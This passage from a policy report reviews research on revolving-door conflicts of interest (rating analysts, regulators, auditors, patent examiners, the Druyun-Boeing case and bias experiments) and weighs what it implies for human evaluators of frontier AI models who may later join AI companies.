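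Research on equity analysts, who advise investors about shares, suggests that what the new employer wants also matters. Kempf's draft cites work by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, which found that equity analysts who became independent directors of companies had been too sympathetic to management and had performed poorly compared with their peers. A bank that designs securities needs someone who can judge them, whereas a chief executive might like a director who isn't very critical. Inside an AI company, a safety team presumably has more use for a rigorous evaluator than a policy team does.

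Kempf suggests that the choice of sample explains much of the disagreement between studies of the revolving door. Researchers who look at people's work as a whole tend to find that job prospects do good or no harm, while those who look at how people treated the organisation that later hired them tend to find bias.

An analyst at Moody's could impress one bank by rating other banks' deals accurately. There are so few frontier AI companies that judging potential employers is probably a far larger share of an AI evaluator's work. If 25 of the 50 deals in the example above had come from the bank the analyst hoped to join, the average error would have been exactly two notches, and the favours would have cancelled the whole benefit of the extra effort.

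### The people nobody hired

Researchers can see who changed jobs, but they can't see who wanted to. That is a serious problem for studying a prospective employment conflict.

Comparing analysts who were later hired by a company they rated with those who stayed at the agency can make the bias look too small. Suppose that 40 of an agency's 100 analysts want to work for a company they all rate, and each of the 40 adds one notch to its rating. The company hires 10 of them. On average, the 10 inflated their ratings by only two-thirds of a notch more than the 90 who stayed, because 30 of the 90 also added a notch. A researcher who relies on this comparison will also think that 10 analysts were biased, when 40 were.

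The same comparison can also indicate bias where there is none. Suppose the prospect of a job influences nobody, but half of the analysts honestly rate the company one notch higher than the other half do. If the company hires 10 analysts from the more favorable half, they will look more than half a notch more generous than the analysts who stayed. Looking at changes over time, as Cornaggia and colleagues did, removes this error only if the hired analysts' opinion of the company was stable.

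A study by Ben Lourie, reported on by Business Insider, found that equity analysts who went to work for a company they covered became more optimistic about it, and more pessimistic about other companies, before the move. Analysts who took a different job first, and only later joined a company they had covered, showed no such change. If companies were simply hiring analysts who already favored them, this second group should have been more optimistic too.

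Another way round the problem is to study everyone who judges a potential employer, including those who never leave. Horton, Serafeim and Wu did this with analysts who cover banks, according to Kempf's draft. These analysts tend to forecast a company's earnings too high at the start of the year and too low at the end, especially when the company is a potential employer. A low forecast late in the year makes a company look good because it is easy to beat. But potential employers may differ from other companies in ways that also affect the forecasts, which weakens the comparison. A similar study of AI evaluators might compare how they treat companies that could plausibly hire them with how they treat foreign developers that almost certainly won't, though language and access would complicate this.

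### Enforcement lawyers and bank supervisors

Regulators are harder to study than rating analysts because there is usually no second regulator judging the same company and no surveillance team that later corrects the first judgement.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes companies to court for publishing false accounts, and some of its trial lawyers later join private law firms. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, asked whether lawyers who were about to leave had gone easy on the companies. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, follows 336 lawyers through 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Enforcement was tougher when the SEC's lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against the SEC. According to IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers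 may suffer greater penalties, study shows*, a larger share of losses was collected as damages in these cases, criminal proceedings were more likely, and the chief executive was more likely to be a defendant. The overall pattern fits the idea that lawyers are tough in order to show their skill, though the study also found some evidence that lawyers went easy to please future employers.

Tougher enforcement is not necessarily more accurate. Kempf points out that nobody knows how harsh a regulator ought to be, so a severe outcome might reflect skill, excessive harshness or just a stronger case. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examines how that study measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight.

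The future employer in this study was also a law firm, not the company on trial. A law firm can benefit from a strict SEC, because companies that fear prosecution need more lawyers. An AI company under evaluation gets no comparable benefit from a damaging report, so the SEC result is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem.

Court cases are also only a small part of what the SEC does. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, describes former SEC employees who help companies influence new rules, block shareholder proposals and win exemptions from federal law. A critic quoted in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* accepted the study's findings, but doubted that any single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

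*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracks the careers of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators, using CVs from a professional networking site (described on Cochrane's economics blog, 2014). If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should leave when enforcement is lax. Lucca and colleagues found that more people left regulation when enforcement was intense, and that even more joined. They interpret this as evidence for "regulatory schooling", in which strict rules make knowledge of the rules more valuable to banks.

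This is reasonable evidence against a bargain on a large scale, but the study didn't measure how individual regulators treated individual banks. Some supervisors could have been lenient with their future employers during a crackdown without visibly changing the totals. An analysis of regulators' decisions would be more persuasive, and Kempf cites one by Agarwal and three colleagues, which found that lenient regulators had worse job prospects in finance.

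Lucca and colleagues' data show that agencies found it harder to keep people. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 were still regulators three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest, as one would expect from Bond and Glode's model.

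*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied what happens to financial firms after they hire former regulators. Its sample covers 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one director or senior executive with a regulatory background, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. In the quarter after such a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell significantly and its risk management increased. The effect was strongest for people who had worked for prudential regulators, the agencies that directly monitor how much risk firms take, and was absent at unregulated firms. Firms therefore seem to hire former regulators at least partly for their knowledge of risk.

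Investors welcomed these hires. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day of the announcement, and by 0.8% when the hire was a director or one of the top three executives. Former regulators also earned more than comparable executives. Neither fact helps much in choosing between the theories, because investors and firms would value influence over the regulator as well as expertise. Even the fall in risk has another possible explanation, since a firm that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former regulator to help. The study's largest limitation for this report is that it begins when the regulator joins the firm, so it cannot rule out that a regulator who managed the firm's risks well had earlier treated it leniently for years.

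Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang traced the careers of 1,338 top federal regulators at 50 agencies between 2000 and 2022, and found that those who moved between government and the private sector enforced rules more strictly. But this is a correlation, and it concerns heads of agencies more than the staff who examine individual companies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues from its own data that the effects vary with the agency a person leaves and the job they take, so an average over 50 agencies may not describe any one of them well.

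### Auditors who face a former colleague

Companies often hire senior people from the firms that audit them, and most of the research concerns what happens afterwards. When a partner becomes a client's finance director, for example, the remaining auditors have to challenge a former colleague or boss. If they are lenient, the reason may be trust or friendship rather than hope of following the partner to the company. These studies are therefore closer to a test of cultural capture than of a prospective employment conflict.

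Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, studied company accounts for 1998 and 1999. Accruals are the part of reported profit that doesn't correspond to cash received or paid in the year, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. They involve judgement, so managers can use them to make profits look better. Menon and Williams used a statistical model to predict each company's normal accruals and treated the remainder as abnormal. Companies that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than other companies. This held for the net figure, which suggests that profits were inflated, and for the size of the accruals whether they raised or lowered profit.

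An abnormal accrual may just be a transaction that the model predicts badly, so it doesn't prove that the accounts are false. The study also doesn't show that the former partner caused the abnormal accruals. Companies with complicated finances may have unusual accruals and also be more eager to hire an experienced auditor, and statistical controls can only partly allow for that.

In a letter to the SEC about his own research, Geiger (2002) reported that companies that hired finance staff from their current audit firm had larger discretionary accruals than companies that hired from elsewhere, including from other audit firms. People from other audit firms have much the same training, so the tie with the current auditor seems a likelier explanation for the difference than training does. Geiger thought the result supported the employment limits in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but said he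 could not test whether those limits would work.

Later research on a different role found the opposite. UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni* describes a study of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor, at 4,906 companies over nine years from 2004. Companies with a former partner of their own auditor on the committee were 21% less likely to misstate their results and 26% less likely to be late in reporting serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Careful companies may be more likely to appoint such people, so the former partners may not explain the whole difference. The study period also began after Sarbanes-Oxley, when auditors worked under stricter rules than in 1998.

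The former auditor's new role probably explains much of the difference. A finance director produces the accounts and can benefit if old colleagues check them less carefully, while an audit committee member is responsible for making sure the audit is thorough. If AI is similar, a former evaluator who handles an AI company's dealings with their old team would be a greater concern than one who checks the company's own safety tests.

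## Studies of defence officials, patent examiners and drug reviewers

Darleen Druyun, the US Air Force's top career procurement officer until she retired in 2002, is the clearest proven case of a future job changing an official's decisions. She admitted favouring Boeing while negotiating a job there. Such proof is rare because it usually requires a confession. Most other evidence on government officials consists of counts of people who changed jobs, which can't show whether anyone was biased. A few studies link officials' decisions to their later employers. The most informative is about patent examiners, whose work also has the most in common with AI evaluation.

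### A proven case

In 2000 Boeing hired Druyun's daughter and future son-in-law at Druyun's request, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). In 2002 Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, recruited Druyun herself. In between, she was responsible for dozens of Boeing contracts and for a $23 billion plan to lease refuelling aircraft from the company. Her Boeing job paid $250,000 a year plus a $50,000 signing bonus, which Air & Space Forces Magazine put at more than double her Air Force pay.

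In April 2004 Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the federal conflict-of-interest law. She still insisted then that her offence was technical and that she had always upheld the government's interest. Fox News' *Former Air Force Official Gets 9 Months in Boeing Contract Conspiracy* reports that she changed her account after failing a lie-detector test required by her plea deal. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty* (2004), she admitted giving investigators false information in two interviews, and favouring Boeing in certain negotiations because of the job talks and the company's other favours. Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, citing court records, reports that one of her concessions was a higher price for the refuelling aircraft. In October 2004 a federal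 judge sentenced her to nine months in prison, seven months of community confinement, three years of supervised release and a $5,000 fine.

Boeing (2004) stated that it had dismissed Druyun and Sears in November 2003, after an internal investigation, and had reported the matter to the authorities itself. Sears also pleaded guilty. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million to settle claims over Druyun's hiring and claims that it had used a competitor's documents to win rocket-launch contracts, so the sum overstates the cost of hiring her. The lease of the refuelling aircraft never went ahead.

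The case shows that the prospect of a job can influence an experienced official even when negotiating for that job is a crime. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that such influence is hard to detect. Investigators already knew about the job talks and the contracts, yet Druyun admitted to favouring Boeing only after the lie-detector test. A rule that covered only an evaluator's own next employer would miss jobs for relatives, like those in Druyun's case.

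### What counts of job moves leave out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, has twice counted how many former Defense Department officials work for the department's contractors. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that 52 large contractors employed 2,435 former senior and procurement officials in 2006. From a sample of job histories, GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts belonging to their former agency, and at least nine could have worked on the same contracts they had overseen. GAO added that every case might have a good justification.

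GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that 14 contractors employed 1,718 former senior and procurement officials of the US Defense Department in 2019. Over the previous six years, 100,660 such officials had left the department, so fewer than 2% of them were working for one of these companies. GAO's earlier report covered a different number of contractors and a different pool of officials, so comparing the two can't show whether moves became more or less common.

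Neither count records what these people decided before they left. A table like GAO's would have counted Druyun the same way as a colleague who had negotiated hard with Boeing and got a job there anyway. It would have left out an official who had favoured Boeing in the hope of an offer that never came.

Counts of known offences are also a poor measure of bias. GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former Defense Department staff over about a decade, but the department's inspector general doesn't track how many allegations it receives or confirms, and doesn't investigate them all. In one case GAO describes, a product manager looked for work at Amazon and elsewhere while working on a large cloud-computing contract. The inspector general found that he had failed to disclose his talks with Amazon and had made false statements about them, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute.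 The finding that he concealed the talks doesn't show whether his work on the contract favoured Amazon.

Even counting the moves is difficult. In 2008 the contractors' own records contained 1,263 of the former officials, about half the number GAO found by matching personnel files to tax records. In 2021 ten contractors reported 816 people, while GAO found 1,149. Anyone who counts moves between AI evaluators and AI companies will not have tax records and will probably miss people too.

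In a 2016 research letter in The BMJ, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad used LinkedIn, published papers and other public sources to trace the later jobs of 55 people who had reviewed blood and cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of the 55 left, and 15 of those later worked or consulted for the drug industry. That is 58% of those who left and 27% of all the reviewers. The true share may be higher, because Bien and Prasad couldn't find later jobs for everyone, as The Hospitalist notes.

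Prasad told The Scientist's *Q&A* that the chance of an industry job may make a reviewer "more likely to want to be agreeable", a reasonable hypothesis that the study doesn't test. Bien and Prasad found no impropriety, and they didn't compare the drug reviews of those who left for industry with the reviews of those who stayed. In their letter, quoted in Mezher's *FDA and the Public Interest* (2016), they call the move from regulating companies to advising them "logical". Specialists in cancer-drug trials have few other places to use that knowledge, so a high share going to industry would be unsurprising even if every review had been strict. A similar count for AI evaluators could likewise show how many face a prospective employment conflict, which is worth knowing, but not whether the conflict affected their evaluations.

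### Contracts before and after a hire

Researchers can learn more about why a company hires former officials by checking when it benefits. The company should do better before the hire if officials earn their later jobs through favours, and afterwards if it hires them for their knowledge or contacts.

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* applies this test to US government contracts between 2000 and 2018, using the careers of about 420,000 people in top corporate posts. In the year after a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, the company was 82% more likely to receive a contract from that agency than it had been three or more years before the appointment. In the year before the appointment, it was already 75% more likely. The average chance that a given agency would sign a contract with a given company in any year was under 3%, so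 the 75% rise amounts to about two percentage points.

Emery and Faccio (2025) conclude in their summary, *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, that there is no systematic evidence of favours in exchange for jobs. They point out that a company may hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. The early rise also wasn't linked to presidential appointees, who have the most power to grant favours. These are good reasons not to treat the early rise as proof. But the early rise is nearly as large as the later one, so the study leaves the question more open than they suggest. The study also measures only contracts, so it would miss an official who supervised a company leniently.

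The evidence of harm after the move is stronger. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after such an appointment, and Emery and Faccio put the extra cost to the government at nearly $30 billion over the whole period. Some of the officials who agreed to the new prices may have hoped for similar jobs, but the study can't separate the effect of that hope from the effect of a former colleague's negotiating skill.

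Research on Japan suggests that an exchange of jobs for contracts need not depend on an individual official's hope of being hired. Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2021), in *Regulatory capture in public procurement*, linked officials' moves into contracting companies to the government contracts those companies won. Comparing each company with itself over time, they found evidence consistent with companies giving jobs to former officials in exchange for more contracts. The officials' own organisations seemed heavily involved in the exchange, which didn't look like a private deal between one official and one company.

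*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) explains why a Japanese ministry would want to find jobs for its retiring officials. Civil servants in Japan earn less than they could elsewhere and typically retire at around 60, before they can draw a pension, so a ministry that reliably finds them a second job can recruit better people. Using records of every former civil servant's first job after leaving government, Incerti found that companies mostly want senior officials from the powerful economic ministries, and that companies which hire them then receive more government loans. Lower-ranking officials more often go to non-profits linked to the ministries, and these non-profits win more valuable contracts when former officials are in charge. These benefits come after the hire, so they don't show that anyone softened a decision beforehand.

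If organisations can take part in the bargain, an official might favour a company that hires their colleagues, even if it will never hire them. An AI evaluator could come under similar pressure if it attracted young researchers partly because its staff often moved on to frontier AI companies. Removing one person with a job offer from an evaluation wouldn't remove that pressure. There is no evidence that any AI evaluator has acted this way, and Japanese officials, unlike the staff of AI evaluators, are mostly generalists at the end of their careers.

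### A million patent decisions

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant patents. Most inventors hire a law firm to write the application and argue for it before the examiner, and many examiners later go to work for these firms. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million decisions made between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners who made them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners.

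The office sorts applications by technology and sends each one to a small group of specialists, such as one that handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Allocation within the group is close to random. This matters because an examiner who could choose might please a law firm by picking its easiest applications, which would look like leniency in the data but do no harm.

Examiners have a lot of discretion once they have an application. Its core is a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner usually rejects some or all of the claims at first, and the law firm narrows them and tries again. Nearly any application can succeed if the firm narrows it enough, so a failure usually means that the examiner held out until the applicant gave up. A supervisor has to review the decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp. The cover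 sheet on the patent office's letters names the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

Examiners who later left for a law firm were between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent if the application came from the firm that would hire them. The average grant rate was 63%. The problem in interpreting this gap is the same as with rating analysts, and Tabakovic and Wollmann set it out in an equation:

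y = θx + η + ε.

Here y is how much protection an examiner gives a law firm's application, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. The examiner's honest opinion of what the application deserves is the sum of η, which may be related to wanting the job, and ε, which isn't. If θ is above zero, wanting the job itself makes the examiner lenient. But if examiners want to work for firms whose applications they admire, η and x rise together, and the firms that hire them will have higher grant rates even when θ is zero.

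The 8.5-point estimate adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each law firm's general success, which rules out the simplest versions of this problem. An innocent explanation would therefore have to involve a particular examiner thinking unusually well of a particular firm's applications.

To test that explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that departing examiners might have joined but didn't. No record shows which firms an examiner considered, so they used location, assuming that someone who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there. They excluded all applications from the firm that hired the examiner. Departing examiners were still 5.0 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to other firms in the same postal district, and 2.3 points more likely to grant one to firms elsewhere in the same city. As in the studies of rating analysts, the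 comparison group includes people who hoped to leave but never did, so the true effect could be larger.

Leniency also varied with the job market. Private firms hired about three times as many examiners in a year of strong growth, such as 2005, as in 2009. The gap in favour of the future employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 in strong years. Admiration for a law firm can't easily explain that difference. But this test is less strict than the main one, because it doesn't compare each examiner with themselves, and different kinds of people may leave in strong and weak years.

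The last test of motive uses where examiners went to university. They chose their universities before they joined the office, so the applications they later read can't have influenced the choice. Examiners who left tended to join law firms near their old universities, and while still at the office they had granted more patents to firms near those universities. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference, which counts against loyalty to a familiar place as the explanation.

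The extra patents were also worse. Later patents tend to cite useful ones, and the patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations. If the examiners had been recognising good work that their colleagues undervalued, these patents should have been cited at least as often as others. The examiners also seem to have let future employers keep broader claims. Examination adds an average of about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, and extra words usually narrow what it covers. Examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for a future employer, though the data on claims contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann couldn't correct.

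Each of these results could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that fits them all. The study is therefore the strongest evidence from government that the prospect of a job makes technical judgements more lenient. It doesn't show that anyone struck a deal. As Tabakovic and Wollmann put it, a person may avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for an important favour. Some of the leniency may also come from familiarity, since examiners can speak to a firm's lawyers by phone or in person and don't have to record these conversations.

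Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as an argument for restricting examiners' later jobs, because patents granted by departing examiners received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. Like Kempf's rating analysts, departing examiners seem to have done better work in general but to have been too generous in a minority of cases. The total damage was probably also limited, because they handled only 7% of applications and most of those would have come from firms that never hired them.

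### How these jobs compare with AI evaluation

Patent examiners resemble AI evaluators more closely than the other groups researchers have studied in this way. They have technical degrees, and the patent office recruits most of them straight from university. Those who leave usually do so after only a few years, for employers that want the skills they used as examiners. Applicants also argue with examiners during the review, much as a developer comments on an evaluator's draft.

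Unlike the law firms that hire SEC lawyers, a patent firm also gains from leniency, because it needs its clients' applications to succeed. The comparison with AI evaluators is still imperfect, because an evaluator judges the prospective employer's own product. The AI company therefore has more to gain from a mild report, but also more reason than a law firm to want someone who can find real faults.

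The table compares the jobs on the features that seem most likely to matter. The entries for drug reviewers and AI evaluators are rougher than the others.

| Job | Discretion | How errors come to light | Likely employers | Pay after a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement official | High for senior officials | Audits, renegotiated contracts, criminal inquiries | A few large contractors dominate | More than double in Druyun's case |
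| Patent examiner | High, with weak supervision | Citations and comparison with many similar decisions | Many law firms | Higher, often by tens of thousands of dollars |
| Drug reviewer | Shared with colleagues and managers | Later trials and side effects in patients | Many drug companies | Usually higher |
| AI evaluator | High in elicitation and wording, but shared with a team | Incidents, or later tests of the same model | A few frontier AI companies | Probably much higher, often with company shares |

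An AI evaluator has less power over the result than a patent examiner, who can grant a legal right almost alone. Colleagues may notice if an evaluator goes easy on a company, unless they hope to work there too. Most evaluators also can't block a model's release, so a mild report is worth less to the company than a patent is to an applicant. This could change where the law requires an audit.

Errors are much harder to measure in AI evaluation. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect a difference of 8.5 percentage points because they had a million decisions, all of which ended in a grant or an abandonment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, a study of AI evaluators would need roughly 475 judgements of companies that later hired the evaluator and as many of other companies. The system cards described earlier cite far fewer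 outside evaluations, and these don't share a common pass mark. Such a study therefore isn't feasible yet, and the lack of one isn't evidence for or against bias among evaluators.

AI has one advantage here. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same unless the developer changes them. If the developer keeps an old version available, a second team can later test it for abilities the first team missed. The second team would have to use only methods that existed at the time of the first evaluation, because otherwise it might mistake progress in elicitation for leniency by the first team.

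AI evaluation looks more like defence than patents in its number of employers. Four companies employed two-thirds of the former defence officials in GAO's 2021 count, while at least 22 law firms each hired eight or more of the patent examiners. An examiner who annoyed one firm therefore had far more alternatives than an AI evaluator has.

The pay gap between the patent office and the private sector was fairly modest. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, including incentive pay. A patent agent, who doesn't need a law degree, could expect $100,000 or more, and a newly qualified patent attorney up to $160,000. Leniency appeared among examiners whose pay might rise by half, or perhaps double, if they moved. Frontier AI companies can probably offer evaluators a larger increase.

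## Experiments on biased judgement and on disclosure

Studies of rating analysts and patent examiners can't completely separate wanting a job at a company from thinking well of it, because people choose where they hope to work. Experimenters can separate the two by randomly choosing who gets an incentive to favour one side. Admiration should then be about equally common in both groups, so if the groups judge differently, the incentive is the likely cause. These experiments are less realistic, however. Most involve students or members of the public and a few dollars, and no known experiment has varied people's prospects of working for the organisation they judge. But experiments can test whether biased people know that they are biased and whether it helps to tell readers about a conflict, which records of past decisions mostly can't show.

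### Bias that survived a reward for accuracy

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which a company's accounts pushed the limits of the rules. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but a line or two of text produced it, with no real client or money at stake. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

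In the second experiment, 112 people bargained in groups of four over the price of a company called E-Settle. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side on what the company was worth. Each agent then made a private estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. An agent who had slanted the advice only for the client's benefit should not have slanted this estimate. But the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same information.

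The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they badly underestimated how much. On average, sellers' agents thought it had raised their private estimate by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Those effects would explain a gap of about $1 million between the two groups' estimates, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million.

Pay made little difference to the private estimates. Agents paid a flat fee of $9 were biased too, although they had nothing to gain from helping their client. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to one side influenced the agents more than money did. This conclusion is less certain than the main result, because the 56 agents were divided between two roles and three pay schemes, with only about nine in each combination. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

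The agents were also supposed to take sides, unlike AI evaluators. The agents may have kept to their public figure in private just to be consistent, and $3 is a small incentive to reconsider. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would probably feel even more pressure to be consistent. They think a more serious limitation is that nobody in the experiments risked punishment for fraud. The experiment with auditors is closer to AI evaluation because auditors are supposed to be neutral, but it didn't test whether the auditors believed their own answers.

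### Deliberate and sincere softening

One evaluator might believe that a model is dangerous but report that it isn't, while another might sincerely but wrongly believe that it is safe. Both reports would understate the danger, but only the first evaluator would know it. Experimenters could tell the two apart by also asking each for a private estimate of the danger and paying them for accuracy. The first evaluator's estimate would be accurate, while the second's would understate the danger as much as the report did.

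Evaluators could easily soften their findings without meaning to during elicitation, because someone who would rather not find a problem may honestly feel that the team has tried hard enough. A lie-detector test like the one Druyun failed would probably not detect this bias, because the evaluator hasn't lied.

Punishment should work better against deliberate softening than against unconscious bias, because people can't easily correct a bias they don't notice. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. Preregistration avoids this problem because evaluators have to follow a scoring rule written in advance, whether or not they know they are biased.

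Experience may not protect people from bias either. Messier and Schmidt (2018) found that more experienced auditors were more likely to correct errors in full when the client put no pressure on them, but also more likely to waive the errors when it did. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) found that auditors who had reported a serious weakness in a client's financial controls then accepted more aggressive accounting from that client, perhaps because they felt the first report had earned them some leeway. If AI evaluators behave the same way, one severe finding is poor evidence that the rest of a report is strict.

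### The nearest experiments to a future job

One pay scheme in the E-Settle experiment seems to be the closest researchers have come to testing a prospective employment conflict. Agents on this scheme received $3, plus between nothing and $10 of "future business" that the client could award after the negotiation. Only 17% of them simply endorsed their client's valuation, compared with about half of the other agents. Two-thirds of the changes they proposed pushed the client's case further. They seem to have been trying to look useful, but their private estimates were not significantly more biased than other agents'. The group had fewer than 20 people, and their clients wanted an advocate, so the result is weak evidence of whether an evaluator would try to impress an AI company by being lenient or by being rigorous.

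Murray, Frijters and Vorster (2015), in *Give and You Shall Receive*, studied how people begin to trade favours. Four anonymous players took part in each game. In every round, one player gave a prize of $25, in experimental money, to one of the others, who then gave out the next prize. Everyone also received $1, $2 or $3 depending on how productive the winner was that round, so the group earned the most if the most productive player always won. Two players could earn more by passing the prize back and forth. Over 25 rounds, they would earn $725 between them and the other two would earn $100 between them. The group's total would be $100 less than the most it could have earned.

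Murray reports in *How Biology Explains Back-Scratching Between Wall Street and Government* that such alliances formed at some point in 84% of the groups. Members said they felt cooperative and not guilty, but they hid the alliance when asked about it in a later survey. The alliances support one premise of the unspoken bargain, that favours can become mutual without a contract. Randomly changing who gave out the prize made new alliances rarer but didn't break up existing ones. Players in this game returned favours within a round or two, whereas an evaluator may wait years for a job and can't be sure of getting it.

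Other experiments concern someone else's job with a client. Kaplan and Whitecotton (2001), in *An examination of auditors' reporting intentions*, studied whether auditors would report a colleague who had a job offer from a client. An experiment with 140 audit managers, described in CFO magazine, varied whether the client's finance chief was a former partner at the managers' own firm. *An examination of perceptions of auditor independence and financial reporting quality* (2010) is about perceptions of auditors' independence after a colleague leaves to work for a client.

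Researchers could probably test directly whether the prospect of a job biases evaluators. They could hire people to examine a model with a known hidden flaw, and tell a random half of them that the developer recruits from among its testers. They could compare how many people in each half found the flaw and how serious they said it was. Sealed private estimates of the flaw's severity would help show whether any softening in the reports was deliberate.

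### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But an audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors made the readings up.

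For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

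Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so a difference in who did the audits can't explain the result. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to find out.

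The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. It did not change their career prospects or stop a plant from hiring its auditor later. It therefore provides evidence about conflicts over funding and selection, but not about how auditors would respond to the prospect of a job.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a single package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that repeat readings alone would do little while plants choose their auditors, because plants would still hire auditors known for leniency. Similarly, central payment and random assignment might not be enough in AI, because evaluators known for leniency could still get jobs at AI companies. Repeat tests on a stored copy of the model would at least make lenient evaluations more likely to be exposed, whatever the evaluator's motive.

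Improved incentives were far more effective in Gujarat than $3 was in the E-Settle experiment. One likely reason is that much of the false reporting in Gujarat was deliberate, with auditors inventing readings. Pollution readings also leave less room for sincere error than company valuations. AI evaluation involves both kinds of judgement. Scoring a fixed test is more like taking a pollution reading, while deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is more like valuing E-Settle.

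### When disclosure made advice worse

Disclosing a conflict is much cheaper than assigning and paying evaluators centrally. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the best-known experiment on whether disclosure works, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked 147 students to play either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote a suggested value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate.

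Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For some of the advisers with a conflict, a note in bold type under the suggestion disclosed it. All advisers also made a private estimate and earned more if it was accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

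| What the adviser earned more for | Adviser's private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. Advisers suggested values about $3.30 above their private estimates when their conflict was undisclosed, and about $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Estimators trusted the disclosed advice a little less, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their errors grew.

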